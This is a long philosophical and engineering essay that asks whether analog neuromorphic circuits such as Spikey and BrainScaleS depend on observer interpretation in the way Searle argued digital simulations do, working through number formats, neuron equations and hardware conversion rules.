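# Do analog silicon neurons depend on an observer's interpretation as digital simulations do?

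## Searle's claim and why analog chips look like an exception

A silicon neuron is an analog circuit whose voltages and currents change over time according to equations like those that describe a nerve cell. Engineers put hundreds or thousands of them on a chip, usually to run models of nervous systems faster than a conventional computer can, or with much less power. Such models more commonly run as digital simulations, in which a program solves a neuron's equations in small time steps and stores each result as a pattern of bits.

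A digital simulation and an analog silicon neuron can produce much the same voltage curve for the same model cell, but they seem to differ in how much they depend on people's interpretation. The philosopher John Searle argued in the early 1990s that a machine computes only under an interpretation that someone gives it. A digital simulation of a neuron is a computation, so if Searle is right, it depends on someone reading the bits in a certain way. The silicon neuron looks like an exception because it has a real voltage on a capacitor, and that voltage follows the neuron equation even when nobody reads it.

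### Mass and money

Searle's argument distinguishes intrinsic features, which a thing has whether or not anyone interprets it, from observer-relative features, which it has only because someone interprets or uses it in a certain way. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle counts gravitational attraction as intrinsic and being a five-dollar bill as observer-relative. The bill's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but its value cannot be found by examining the paper. Searle's test in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) is to imagine that there had never been any observers or users and ask what the world would still contain. It would still contain mountains, molecules and masses. It might also contain chair-shaped objects, but they would not be chairs because nobody would use or regard them as chairs.

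Observer-relative does not mean arbitrary. Searle allows that some objects make better chairs than others because of their intrinsic features. A thing should also keep its observer-relative status when nobody is looking, though the word "observer" suggests otherwise. For this reason, the philosopher John Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, objects to Searle's vocabulary while accepting much of his conclusion. A banknote in a locked drawer is still money because of something a central bank did in the past. Preston thinks that computers are similar. Somebody once matched the machine's electrical states to 0s and 1s, and given that history, there is an objective answer to whether the machine is a computer.

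This seems right, so one should ask of a silicon neuron whether someone had to make an assignment, at some time, for the circuit to be doing what people say it does. It hardly matters whether anyone is watching the chip.

Preston also objects that Searle restricts "intrinsic" to the properties that physics studies. Pumping is not a term of physics, Preston argues, yet a heart plainly pumps blood whatever anyone thinks. But Searle (1990) himself uses the pumping heart as an example of something intrinsic in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, so the two are closer on this point than Preston suggests.

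### From symbols to assignment

Searle made the argument in that 1990 paper, an address to the American Philosophical Association, and repeated it with small changes in the 1992 book. He was arguing against the view that the brain is a digital computer.

Searle begins from the definition of computation that goes back to Alan Turing. A Turing machine follows a program to rewrite 0s and 1s on a tape, which it shifts one square at a time. A real computer has no tape and no literal 0s and 1s inside it, but it still meets the definition, which requires only states that someone could treat as 0s and 1s. Computation is therefore defined in terms of symbols.

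Searle next argues that being a symbol is not a physical property, since physics does not define "symbol" or "same symbol". He takes an example from the philosopher Ned Block, who described electrical gates in which 4 volts and 7 volts serve as the two binary digits. Block called the assignment conventional and added that one could build equivalent gates out of cats, mice and cheese. Searle contrasts computers, which have no particular physical effect in common, with carburetors, which must produce one. Manufacturers can therefore make a carburetor of brass or steel, but nobody proposes to make one of pigeons.

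Searle concludes from these two premises that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." He allows one exception, a conscious person deliberately working through a calculation.

This argument is easily confused with Searle's more famous claim that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matched the program's structure. That is a triviality argument, of the kind Hilary Putnam also made. If any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, almost anything computes almost everything. By 1992 Searle no longer thought this a serious problem, because a better definition of computation could require the right causal structure, including facts about what the system would have done in other circumstances, which would rule out the wall. He held that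 his main argument would still stand, because even a state with the right causes and effects counts as computational only once someone has given it a computational role. He granted that scientists might find in a brain a pattern of events with the same structure as a running text editor, but for him, calling that pattern a computation made a further claim.

Critics have questioned this "something more". Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, takes Searle to hold that people assign syntax to physical systems arbitrarily. He examines Searle's arguments for this claim and concludes that they need not trouble a realist about computation. Preston reports that one of Endicott's replies is that some ways of treating a thing are correct and others are not. Preston grants this but thinks it misses the point, since people must still choose among equally correct assignments.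 Engineers can call the high voltage 1 or 0, and the choice makes no difference.

But that last remark can be used against Searle. If the choice of convention makes no difference, it is not obvious why having to choose one would mean that an observer assigns the whole computation. In stating his argument, Searle does not distinguish conventions that make a difference from those that don't.

### What the neuron equation describes

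The membrane of a nerve cell separates electric charge, creating a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell called the membrane voltage. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other cells, and the voltage then drops back.

An equation of motion states how fast a quantity is changing, given where it stands now. Jeltsch, Pfeil and colleagues (2013), in *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate*, describe a chip from Heidelberg called Spikey, whose 384 silicon neurons follow this equation:

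C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) − Σ gᵢ · (V − Eᵢ)

V is the membrane voltage and dV/dt is its rate of change. C is the capacitance, the charge the membrane holds per volt. The term with g describes a leak, which returns V towards its resting value E faster the further away V is. The sum covers the synapses, the contacts through which other cells act on this one. Each active synapse has a conductance gᵢ and pulls V towards a voltage Eᵢ.

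When all the synapses are silent, V approaches E exponentially with a time constant of C/g. Jeltsch and colleagues give 10 milliseconds as a typical target for this constant. At that value, a cell that starts 10 millivolts above rest will be about 3.7 millivolts above it after 10 milliseconds and about 1.4 after 20.

The equation does not produce spikes, so two extra rules add them. When V crosses the threshold, the neuron emits a spike, and V then stays at a reset value for a short time. Neuroscientists call the equation and these rules together the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

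### Solving the equation and obeying it

A program that simulates this neuron stores V as a number. It calculates the right-hand side of the equation, multiplies it by a small time step, adds the result to V and stores the new value. No part of the machine has to be at the voltage V, or at any voltage proportional to it. *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (Indiveri and Sandamirskaya, 2019) describes digital chips built to simulate neurons, in which many model neurons take turns on one shared circuit. At every update, the circuit has to fetch a neuron's variables from memory and send them back. The chip needs a clock to keep track of time, even for something as simple as the leak.

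Analog emulation runs a model by letting a circuit's own continuous dynamics follow the model's equations. On the Spikey chip, the membrane voltage is the voltage across a capacitor, which stands in for the capacitance of the cell membrane. Jeltsch and colleagues call this a physical model, meaning that measurable quantities in the circuit have biological equivalents, and they contrast its continuous change with the procedure of numerical methods. An oscilloscope can record up to eight of the chip's membrane voltages at once. The capacitor holds the voltage, so the circuit needs no separate memory for it. The circuit also needs no clock to advance the voltage, because "time represents itself", a phrase that Indiveri and Sandamirskaya borrow.

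The Spikey chip is only partly analog. It produces a digital pulse when a neuron's voltage crosses a threshold, and it stores each synapse's strength as a four-bit number. The case for an exception is therefore clearest for the membrane circuit between spikes.

### The exception claim and two doubts about it

The best case for treating analog chips as an exception uses Searle's own premises. His argument starts from symbols, but between spikes the membrane circuit has no 0s and 1s for anyone to assign. It has a voltage, and Searle lists voltage levels among the intrinsic physical features of a system. The circuit also passes his test because, without observers, charge would still leak from the capacitor at a rate that depends on the voltage, so V would still decay towards rest along the same exponential curve. The equation describes a balance of currents that holds in both the circuit and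 the membrane. On this view, the silicon neuron is defined by its physical effects, as a carburetor is.

The claim is that the circuit and the neuron share an equation of motion, not that the circuit *represents* the neuron. Representation seems to depend on use, so Searle could call it observer-relative, like being a chair or a banknote. Sharing an equation is also symmetric, while simulation is not. Searle points out that his word processor simulated a typewriter, but no typewriter simulates a word processor.

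Even if the claim were true, it would not refute Searle, because he could answer that the circuit is not computing at all, just as a nail does not compute how far to travel into the board. The circuit would be an exception only to the narrower idea that every way of running a neuron model on a machine needs an observer to interpret it.

Spikey's circuits run about ten thousand times faster than the cells they model, so the 10 milliseconds above take roughly one microsecond on the chip. To avoid confusion, Jeltsch and colleagues state all times, voltages and currents in biological terms, using a conversion rule that somebody chose. If the circuit matches a neuron only after this conversion, then perhaps the match still depends on an observer's interpretation, as Searle said of the bits, because it depends on the choice of rule.

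The other doubt is about how the leaky integrate-and-fire equation simplifies neurons. Real membranes obey it only roughly, and real spikes do not come from a rule added to an equation. Theorists decided what to leave out, so even if the circuit obeys the equation intrinsically, its connection to neurons may depend on their decision.

In *Models, maps and metaphors*, Erden puts both doubts in a general form while defending Searle. Erden argues that models cannot remove the need for an observer because, like maps, they depend on scaling, interpretation and the omission of whatever someone judged less useful. The comparison is good, but it proves less than Erden wants. A mapmaker chooses the scale and leaves out the footpaths, but those choices don't affect the shape of the actual coastline. No general argument about models will settle how much of a silicon neuron's likeness to a cell depends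 on such choices and how much exists regardless of them.

### Three things an observer might supply

Part of the difficulty is that "interpretation" covers several different contributions. At least three are worth separating.

An observer might supply the *name* of a state. In Block's gates, someone decides that 4 volts stands for one digit and 7 volts for the other. If the names were swapped, the circuit would behave exactly as before, and its states would still be divided into the same two kinds.

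An observer might decide which physical states to group together as one. Searle makes this point when he says that physics does not define "same symbol". A working gate meant to be at 7 volts may be at 6.9 on one occasion and 7.1 on another, and both readings count as the same digit only because they are put in one class. Grouping gives an observer more freedom than naming does, since the wall runs WordStar only if one may treat any collection of molecular arrangements as a single state. But groupings need not be arbitrary. If the next gate responds identically to 6.9 and 7.1 volts, the circuit's own behaviour is a reason to group them.

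Finally, an observer might supply the *unit of measurement*. Changing from volts to millivolts alters every number but leaves the voltages and their ratios the same. Engineers use a scaling convention to report a silicon neuron's volts and microseconds as a biological neuron's millivolts and milliseconds. This resembles a change of unit but goes further, because it pairs durations on the chip with different durations in the biological neuron, such as one microsecond with ten milliseconds. Whether that is as harmless as a change of unit needs an argument.

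The next seven cases, from a digital simulation to a network of silicon neurons, test each of these contributions. Each case requires asking what the physics determines, what a convention determines, and whether a different convention would have made any difference.

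## A neuron equation run on a digital computer

Searle had digital computers in mind, so his argument should fit a digital simulation better than any of the other cases. The simplest simulation covers only the leak, with no synapses and no spikes. With E for the resting voltage and τ for the time constant C/g, the program's rule for each update is then:

V(next) = V + (dt/τ) · (E − V)

Here dt is the time step. Suppose V starts at −40 millivolts, E is −64 millivolts, τ is 10 milliseconds, and the programmer sets dt to 1.25 milliseconds. This step is coarse, but it keeps the arithmetic easy because dt/τ is exactly one eighth. V starts 24 millivolts above rest, and an eighth of 24 is 3, so the next value is −43 millivolts.

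### One update in memory and processor

To simplify a little, a computer's working memory consists of tiny capacitors, each either charged or discharged. Many programs use 32 of them for one number, in a standard format called binary32. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and 23 give a fraction. The number is then

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

For −40, the sign bit is 1, the exponent is 132 and the fraction is 0.25, since 2⁵ × 1.25 is 40. Engineers shorten the 32 bits to eight hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F, each standing for four bits. In this notation −40 is C2200000. The update goes as follows:

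| Step | Number | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The processor fetches V | −40 | C2200000 |
| It fetches E | −64 | C2800000 |
| It subtracts V from E | −24 | C1C00000 |
| It multiplies the result by one eighth | −3 | C0400000 |
| It adds that to V | −43 | C22C0000 |

The processor then writes C22C0000 to the address where it found V, replacing the old pattern.

No charge has leaked to bring V closer to rest. Memory capacitors do leak, and the computer has to recharge them many times a second to keep the stored patterns from fading, but this is unrelated to the leak in the equation.

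### Four conventions

Someone had to choose at least the unit, the address, the time step and the number format before these patterns could stand for a membrane. Changing some of these would affect far more than changing others.

Nothing in memory marks −64 as a number of millivolts. A programmer who preferred volts would store the resting value as −0.064, which is BD83126F instead of C2800000. Every voltage in the run would then have a different bit pattern, but V would still cover the same fraction of its distance to rest at each step, apart from tiny rounding differences.

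The address matters even less. V can sit anywhere in memory, provided that the program's instructions point to the right place.

The time step's length in milliseconds is partly a label, because the program requires only the ratio of the time step to the membrane's time constant, dt/τ, which has no units. The same run can represent a membrane with a time constant of 10 milliseconds advancing in steps of 1.25 milliseconds, or one with a time constant of 20 milliseconds advancing in steps of 2.5 milliseconds. The processor may take a few billionths of a second to compute each update, and an operator could pause it overnight between updates without affecting the result.

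However, the ratio is more than a label, because it affects how accurate the result is. The exact solution of the equation after 1.25 milliseconds is −42.82 millivolts, not −43. Two steps of half the length give −42.91, with about half the error. With a step of 25 milliseconds, V would jump from 24 millivolts above rest to 36 below it, then to 54 above, and the swings would keep growing. The philosopher Claus Beisbart describes the output of scientific simulations as proxies for solutions (Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*), and the quality of the proxy depends on the choice of ratio.

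The number format also affects what the machine does. Near −64, neighbouring binary32 numbers are about four millionths of a millivolt apart. Once V is within four such steps of rest, an eighth of the remaining distance is too small to reach the next number, so the result rounds back to the same value. V therefore stops changing after about a hundred updates, 0.000015 millivolts above rest, whereas the exact solution keeps approaching rest. A 64-bit format would let V get much closer. The error is far too small to matter to a neuroscientist, but it shows that a convention about numbers has physical consequences once engineers have built it into a circuit.

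### Big changes in V and small changes in memory

The patterns for −64 and −40, C2800000 and C2200000, differ in only two of their 32 bits. The nearest number to −64 that the format can represent on the side towards zero is about −63.999996, whose pattern, C27FFFFF, differs from C2800000 in 24 bits. Moving V by 24 millivolts can therefore change only two capacitors, while moving it by four millionths of a millivolt can change 24. Similarly, a car's odometer turns every wheel to record one more mile when it goes from 09999 to 10000.

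Small changes in V do not always change many bits either. The update from −40 to −43 also changes two bits, as many as a change from −40 to −64 would. On an analog chip, the larger drop in V would be eight times the smaller one, and the capacitor would have to lose eight times as much charge.

The philosopher Johannes Brinz bases an argument on this mismatch in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (2026), which *Synthese* accepted after peer review. Brinz distinguishes simulations, which share only a mathematical structure with their target, from duplicates, which must meet further conditions relative to a chosen model.

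Brinz thinks the same computation can run in different physical media, so he does not object that a computer lacks ion channels. A logic gate that works by magnetism can duplicate one that works by voltage. To duplicate a computation, he requires only that each variable in the model correspond to any measurable property of the medium that rises and falls in proportion to it, and that the parts be connected as the model requires.

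Brinz's example is a small neural network that Schaffland and Schöning built out of wooden levers, strings and pulleys. It meets his standard because the sideways displacement of each lever is proportional to a neuron's activity. A digital simulation of the same network doesn't, because when a simulated activity rises by half, no voltage in the memory rises by half. Instead, some capacitors charge and others discharge, and the total charge may rise or fall.

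### Temperature and the number 0.93

One could object that Brinz is looking at too small a scale. No single molecule in a cup of tea has the tea's temperature. Temperature emerges from how all the molecules move, yet physicists measure it and state laws about it. The value of V may emerge from 32 capacitors in the same way. Together, the capacitors would then have a higher-level property, representing −40 or 0.93, that changes exactly as the model's variable does. The binary32 formula would connect the capacitors' states to this property, as statistical mechanics connects the motion of molecules to temperature.

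Brinz raises this objection himself and replies that scale is not the issue. He accepts emergent properties that can be measured without relying on a convention. The order of bodies from colder to hotter reflects real differences in average kinetic energy, and Celsius, Kelvin and Fahrenheit all record that same order. But according to Brinz, a bit pattern represents 0.93 only under a coding scheme, and a different scheme could reverse which of two patterns stands for the larger number.

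Brinz adds that the temperature scales preserve ratios, which isn't quite right. All three scales preserve only the ratios between temperature differences. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, for example, but the same two temperatures in kelvins are about 293 and 283. His comparison still holds despite this small error.

The patterns above confirm his claim about reordering. Computers also have a format for whole numbers, in which C2800000 stands for −1,031,798,784 and C2200000 for −1,038,090,240. The first pattern is the smaller number in binary32 (−64 against −40) but the larger in the whole-number format. A technician who knew only the charges on the capacitors could not tell which order was right.

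### What the adders and comparators contribute

But a simulation does more than store patterns. The program also compares V with the threshold to determine whether the neuron should spike. The processor does this with a comparator, a circuit that takes in two patterns and puts a high voltage on an output line if the first is larger. The line going high is a physical event. The technician could feed in the patterns two at a time, watch the line and arrange them all in order without ever seeing the manual. Mineralogists rank minerals by hardness in a similar way, by testing which scratches which, and nobody concludes from this that the order of hardness is a convention.

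An adder alone does not settle which pattern stands for which number, though other circuits narrow the choice further. Suppose an adder handles the numbers 0 to 7 and subtracts eight whenever a sum exceeds 7. Someone could rename every number by tripling it and subtracting eights until the result is 7 or less, so that 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 6 and 3 becomes 1. The adder would still add correctly under the new names. For example, 1 + 2 = 3 would become 3 + 6 = 1, which is correct because 9 minus 8 is 1.

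However, the new names fail if we add a comparator, because it would rank 3 below 6 and 6 below 1. They also fail with a multiplier, because the old 1 × 2 = 2 would become 3 × 6 = 6, but 18 divided by 8 leaves a remainder of 2. The more circuits a pattern passes through, the fewer ways there are to interpret it so that all of them still do arithmetic.

This suggests that the code is less arbitrary than Brinz claims. The comparator will rank the patterns the same way even if someone changes the standard on paper, and engineers who change it in the hardware have built a different machine.

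Brinz could answer, correctly, that the processor alone does not determine the order. An ordinary processor can compare the same two patterns either as binary32 numbers or as whole numbers, and for C2800000 and C2200000 the two comparisons give opposite results. But the program does determine the order, because its instructions send V to the binary32 circuits. Those instructions are also charges in memory, and they have their effect whether or not anyone reads them.

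He could also say that the circuits respond to the patterns in this order only because engineers designed them to. This is true, and it fits Preston's view that a computer depends on an assignment somebody once made. But designing a thing, whether a circuit or a thermostat, does not make its present behaviour observer-relative.

Bit patterns still differ from temperature. Heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one through almost anything that joins them, with no thermometer present, while two bit patterns side by side in memory don't affect each other. The order of the patterns is a fact about the whole running machine. Brinz is right that it isn't a fact about the memory cells, and that no single voltage or charge in the machine grows in proportion to V. But his argument leaves the observer less to supply than he suggests.

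Searle could accept all this and still hold that we claim something more when we call it a computation. The circuits show only that much of the arithmetic would go on even if no one described it as arithmetic, not that C2200000 *represents* −40.

### Which cells affect which

Brinz's second argument would apply even if representing a number were a measurable property. In a nervous system, or in the wooden network, connected neurons act on each other through the connection between them. In a computer, the memory capacitors for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones. So the machine's physical layout does not match the network's.

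Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B but not onto neuron C, and a program stores their three voltages side by side in memory. When A spikes, the processor reads A's voltage, determines that it has crossed the threshold, looks up the strength of the synapse, and writes a new voltage for B. No current runs from the capacitors that store A's voltage to those that store B's. The processor uses the same wires and adder when it updates C.

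Brinz cites Kohár, who argues more generally in *Illusionism about virtual causation* (2024) that the causal relations people see between objects in a virtual world do not map onto those between the underlying computational processes. For example, a simulated ball seems to knock over a simulated bottle, but the processes in the computer do not affect one another in that pattern.

"No closer causal contact" is true of direct contact but could mislead. If an engineer altered A's bits so that its voltage crossed the threshold, B's bits would be different a moment later and C's would not. This physical difference between the two pairs would exist without any observer. The influence passes through the processor, which handles every other pair as well. Whether this indirect route matters depends on what one wants from the machine. It matters to Brinz because he thinks a model of computation specifies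 how the parts fit together as well as what results they produce. By the same rule, he denies that a one-tape Turing machine duplicates a two-tape one, even if it gets all the same answers.

None of this supports Searle, however. A's capacitors are not wired to B's, and that is an intrinsic physical fact about the computer. The argument gives a reason to think that a digital simulation is organised differently from a brain, but not that its organisation depends on an observer's interpretation.

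### Virtual neurons

Someone might still say that the simulation contains a virtual neuron, whose virtual voltage the programmer measures by printing out V. The philosopher David Chalmers offers support for this in *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), where he argues that objects in virtual reality are real digital objects, not fictions. As Beisbart explains the position, a virtual cat is roughly a data structure, an organised set of stored values that depends on processes in the hardware. One of Chalmers's arguments is that virtual cats seem to cause things, such as the experience of seeing a cat. The data structure actually causes these things, so the cat must be the data structure.

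Beisbart argues that Chalmers's view of virtual reality, if correct, must also apply to scientific simulations, including simulated galaxies, and that this implausibly multiplies objects. A simulated neuron would be an easier case for Chalmers than a galaxy, because the neuron's V, E and dt/τ can stay at the same memory addresses throughout the simulation. Particles drift in and out of a simulated galaxy, so no fixed set of stored values corresponds to it.

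Even so, a virtual voltage is not a voltage. Brinz points out that Chalmers distinguishes virtual properties from the physical properties they mirror. Things defined by what they do are exceptions. Juul (2019), replying to Chalmers in *Virtual Reality*, reports Chalmers's view that a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it really calculates. But a virtual capacitor cannot give anyone a shock. Virtual voltages support at most the claim that the computer duplicates the neuron's computation, and that claim might hold with some other property in place of voltage.

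Beisbart's later paper, *Do Computer Simulations Include Digital Artifacts?* (2024), also challenges that claim. He finds that the facts about a run often don't determine which objects a simulation is supposed to bring into existence. He prefers to say that there are computations, whose results people may interpret in various ways, and that talk of objects inside the simulation is talk about a fiction. Brinz gives the example of a program in which a burning tree sets fire to the trees next to it. The same rules and numbers could also represent patients who infect their neighbours.

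The leaky membrane has the same problem. A cooling object roughly follows the same equation as it approaches the temperature of its surroundings. The run that started at −40 and went to −43 could therefore describe a laboratory sample moved from a freezer at −40 degrees Celsius to one at −64. Every bit in the machine would be the same. If there is a virtual object in memory, nothing there makes it a virtual membrane rather than a virtual sample.

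Beisbart's argument is strong here because it does not depend on how arbitrary the number format is. Even if the circuits fix every number in the run, which quantity those numbers represent is still open. An analog circuit differs because the quantity that changes in it is a voltage, whatever anyone uses it to model, even though its equation also fits the cooling sample.

### Digital neuromorphic chips

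Digital chips built to simulate neurons also fall under this case, even though people call them neuromorphic, or brain-like. *Harnessing Slow Dynamics in Neuromorphic Computation* (Liu, 2019) lists the first generations of Loihi and SpiNNaker among them. Their successors, Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, are also digital. These chips store a neuron's voltage as a bit pattern, so everything above about number formats, comparators and time steps applies to them too.

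The argument about causal contact is weaker here. Both chips divide the work among many small processors, or cores, each with memory close by, and spikes travel between cores as messages. If two connected neurons are on different cores, a physical route carries signals from one to the other. Neurons on the same core still share its circuits.

Brinz says SpiNNaker2 has up to 10 million hardware "neurons", but the title of the paper he cites for this describes a system of 10 million processor cores. By his own argument, these cores shouldn't count as neurons, because a core that stores V as bits has no measurable property proportional to V.

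### If everyone disappeared during the run

If everyone vanished while the leak program was running, as in Searle's test, the capacitors would keep charging and discharging in the same sequence. The pattern for V would pass through C22C0000 and, after about a hundred updates, stick at C27FFFFC. A binary32 comparator would still register that pattern as larger than C2800000. The sequence, the ordering of the patterns and the rounding error are therefore intrinsic to the running machine, even though engineers chose the format that produced them.

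Without an observer's interpretation, the equation's millivolts and milliseconds would be gone, because they were never in the machine. Nothing would make the run a simulation of a membrane rather than of a test tube. Searle is right about this in the digital case, and a better number format or a more brain-like memory layout would not change it.

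## The BrainScaleS neuron and its conversion of volts and microseconds

Each neuron on the BrainScaleS chips, which physicists at Heidelberg developed after Spikey, has a voltage that rises and falls with V in the leak equation. A computer that runs the equation has no such voltage. The chip's voltage ranges over hundreds of millivolts, compared with tens in a nerve cell, and changes a thousand or ten thousand times faster. To compare the chip with a cell, people need a rule that converts one set of numbers into the other. If the likeness exists only because somebody chose that rule, the silicon neuron depends on interpretation too.

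BrainScaleS comes in two generations. The older system has 384 chips on an uncut silicon wafer and runs about ten thousand times faster than biology. BrainScaleS-2 is a single chip with 512 neurons and runs about a thousand times faster than biology. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) explains that both implement the same neuron model.

### Two equations and a reset

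That model is the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx, which Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner published in 2005. It adds two currents to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. One makes the voltage shoot upwards near the threshold, and the other builds up as the neuron fires and holds it back. The equations are:

C · dV/dt = −g_L · (V − E_L) + g_L · Δ_T · exp((V − V_T)/Δ_T) − w + I

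τ_w · dw/dt = a · (V − E_L) − w

The capacitance C, leak conductance g_L and resting value E_L have the same roles as before, and I is the incoming current from synapses or an electrode. *Syn2Logic* (2026), which describes software for designing neuromorphic chips, uses values originally from Brette and Gerstner, with C at 281 picofarads, g_L at 30 nanosiemens and E_L at −70.6 millivolts.

In the exponential term, V_T (here −50.4 millivolts) is a soft threshold, and Δ_T (here 2 millivolts) determines how sharply the current rises around it. At V_T the exponential equals 1, so the current is g_L · Δ_T, or 60 picoamperes. At rest the current is about 25,000 times smaller, which is negligible. At −40.4 millivolts, five Δ_T above the threshold, it is 8.9 nanoamperes, roughly ten times the opposing leak current.

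From there the equation would take V to infinity in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The model therefore needs a cut-off. When V reaches it, the neuron registers a spike and V returns to a reset voltage V_r. *Syn2Logic* sets the cut-off at 0 millivolts and V_r at −60 millivolts.

The adaptation current w has three parameters. Each spike raises w by b, here 80.5 picoamperes. The conductance a, 4 nanosiemens, also makes w depend on the voltage between spikes. The time constant τ_w, 144 milliseconds, determines how fast w follows the voltage and how fast the effect of a spike fades. Under a steady input, the neuron fires quickly at first and then more slowly.

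Small changes to these numbers can change the whole pattern of firing. *Example: Touboul_Brette_2008*, a script for the neuron simulator Brian2, runs 200 copies of an AdEx neuron that differ only in their reset voltage. It reproduces a result on chaotic firing from *Dynamics and bifurcations of the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model* (Touboul and Brette, 2008).

### From the terms of the equation to the parts of the circuit

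The BrainScaleS-2 neuron is a silicon circuit about a twentieth of a millimetre across. In *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022) divide it into blocks that mostly correspond to single terms of the AdEx equations.

The left-hand side of the equation corresponds to a capacitor of up to 2.47 picofarads. The currents from the other blocks all flow onto the capacitor, and its voltage changes at a rate equal to their sum divided by C, without any part of the circuit calculating C · dV/dt.

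The leak is a transconductance amplifier, a circuit whose output current is proportional to the difference between two input voltages. Its inputs are the membrane voltage and E_L, and its output flows back onto the membrane. A separate current, the bias current, sets g_L. In ordinary amplifiers of this kind, the output is proportional only over a narrow input range and then levels off, which would distort the exponential decay. Billaudelle and colleagues therefore apply the input voltage to the bodies of the transistors instead of their gates. The body controls the current more weakly, so the amplifier stays linear over a wider range.

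A single transistor produces the exponential. Just below the gate voltage at which the transistor switches on, a small current flows that grows exponentially with that voltage. Few charge carriers have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier inside the transistor, but each equal reduction of the barrier multiplies their number by the same factor. Engineers adjust Δ_T using an amplifier and a second transistor, acting as a resistor, to scale the membrane voltage before it reaches the gate. Billaudelle and colleagues found the current to be exponential over a thousandfold range. Above that range it saturates, which the equation does not allow for, but by then V is rising so fast that the timing of the spike barely changes.

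Another amplifier and capacitor implement adaptation, representing w as a voltage. When V crosses the cut-off, the circuit resets the membrane voltage to V_r and holds it there for a short period timed by digital logic.

### What the measurements show

Transistors of the same design differ slightly after manufacturing, so neurons with the same settings behave differently. Each BrainScaleS-2 neuron therefore has its own 16 control currents and 8 control voltages, which engineers adjust until it behaves as intended. After this calibration, Billaudelle and colleagues compared 128 neurons with the equations. Without the exponential and adaptation circuits, the intervals between spikes closely matched the equation's predictions across a hundredfold range of membrane time constants.

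They then tried to reproduce several firing patterns that other researchers had described for the full AdEx model, such as regular bursting and a brief burst followed by silence. For most patterns they used the published parameters, which describe cells, and let an automatic procedure find the corresponding circuit settings. All 128 neurons produced the right patterns, with slight deviations in the number and timing of spikes. This is good evidence that the circuit follows the AdEx equations closely, although the test was loose, since a neuron can produce the right pattern even when errors shift individual spikes.

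The list of measured ranges gives the adaptation conductance a as 30 to 1,065 microsiemens, but the unit is almost certainly a misprint. The leak conductance g_L equals the capacitance C, 2.47 picofarads, divided by the membrane time constant, which the list gives as 0.6 to 915 microseconds. So g_L lies between about 2.7 nanosiemens and 4.1 microsiemens. The smallest a would then be seven times the largest possible leak, whereas in Brette and Gerstner's neuron a is less than a seventh of the leak. A membrane held 100 millivolts above rest would also draw at least 3 microamperes of adaptation current, more than twice the largest synaptic current on the list. Nanosiemens would remove these difficulties, and the calculations below assume that unit.

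### Twenty times the voltage, plus 1.8 volts

The older wafer system has an explicit conversion rule. Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, used it to train a network to recognise handwritten digits. They switched off the exponential and adaptation parts of every neuron, so this experiment ran leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on AdEx circuits. Their rule for voltages is:

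V_hardware = 20 · V_bio + 1800 mV

For times, 1 microsecond on the chip counts as 10 milliseconds in the cell. Applied to the neuron they specified, the two rules give:

| Quantity | Cell | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage towards which inhibitory synapses pull | −80 mV | 0.2 V |
| Reset voltage | −64 mV | 0.52 V |
| Resting voltage | −40 mV | 1 V |
| Spike threshold | −37.5 mV | 1.05 V |
| Voltage towards which excitatory synapses pull | 0 mV | 1.8 V |
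| Membrane time constant | 20 ms | 2 µs |
| Synaptic time constant | 5 ms | 0.5 µs |

The numbers 20 and 1800 are practical because they spread the cell's 80 millivolts over most of the chip's output range. That range can span 1.8 volts, according to *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023). A factor of 15 with a suitable offset would also have fitted, so someone had a choice of numbers.

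A rule that multiplies by one constant and adds another is an affine map, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It preserves the ratios between voltage differences. In the cell, the threshold is 2.5 millivolts above rest and the reset is 24 millivolts below it. On the chip, these distances are 50 and 480 millivolts, so the first is 0.104 times the second in both. The map does not preserve ratios between the voltages themselves. The reset is 1.6 times the resting voltage in the cell and about half of it on the chip.

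Forgetting this can make a table in Schmitt and colleagues' paper hard to read. The table lists, as a percentage, how much each parameter still varied between neurons after calibration. For the excitatory voltage the figure is 0.5%, which makes sense only on the chip's scale, where it comes to 9 millivolts. On the cell's scale that voltage is zero, so any percentage of it is also zero. The resting voltage varied by 10%, which is 100 millivolts if the percentage again refers to the chip's scale and 80 if it refers to the cell's. A percentage of a voltage depends on where somebody put the zero, whereas the 10% variation in the membrane time constant is the same in microseconds and milliseconds.

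On either reading, the resting voltages varied by more than the 50 millivolts between rest and threshold, so some neurons probably rested above their threshold and fired without input. Whether they did so does not depend on the scale.

### A chosen rule and measured settings

The conversion rule converts a time constant of 20 milliseconds to 2 microseconds on the chip. Engineers then need a second translation, from that target value to the control current that will produce it in a particular circuit.

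To find the bias current that gives a neuron circuit the desired time constant, someone has to measure the circuit. Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure for BrainScaleS-2 in *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*. The software disturbs the membrane, records the voltage as it decays back to rest, and fits an exponential curve to find the time constant. It then adjusts the bias current and repeats the measurement until the time constant is close enough to the target. The engineer chooses the target, but the circuit determines which bias current reaches it.

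Papers on the older BrainScaleS system, like those on Spikey, often give only the biological cell's values. *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian Inference in Spiking Neural Networks* (Kungl, Schmitt and colleagues, 2019) does so to stay compatible with earlier work. Someone who read only the parameter tables could think that the chip itself operates in millivolts and milliseconds.

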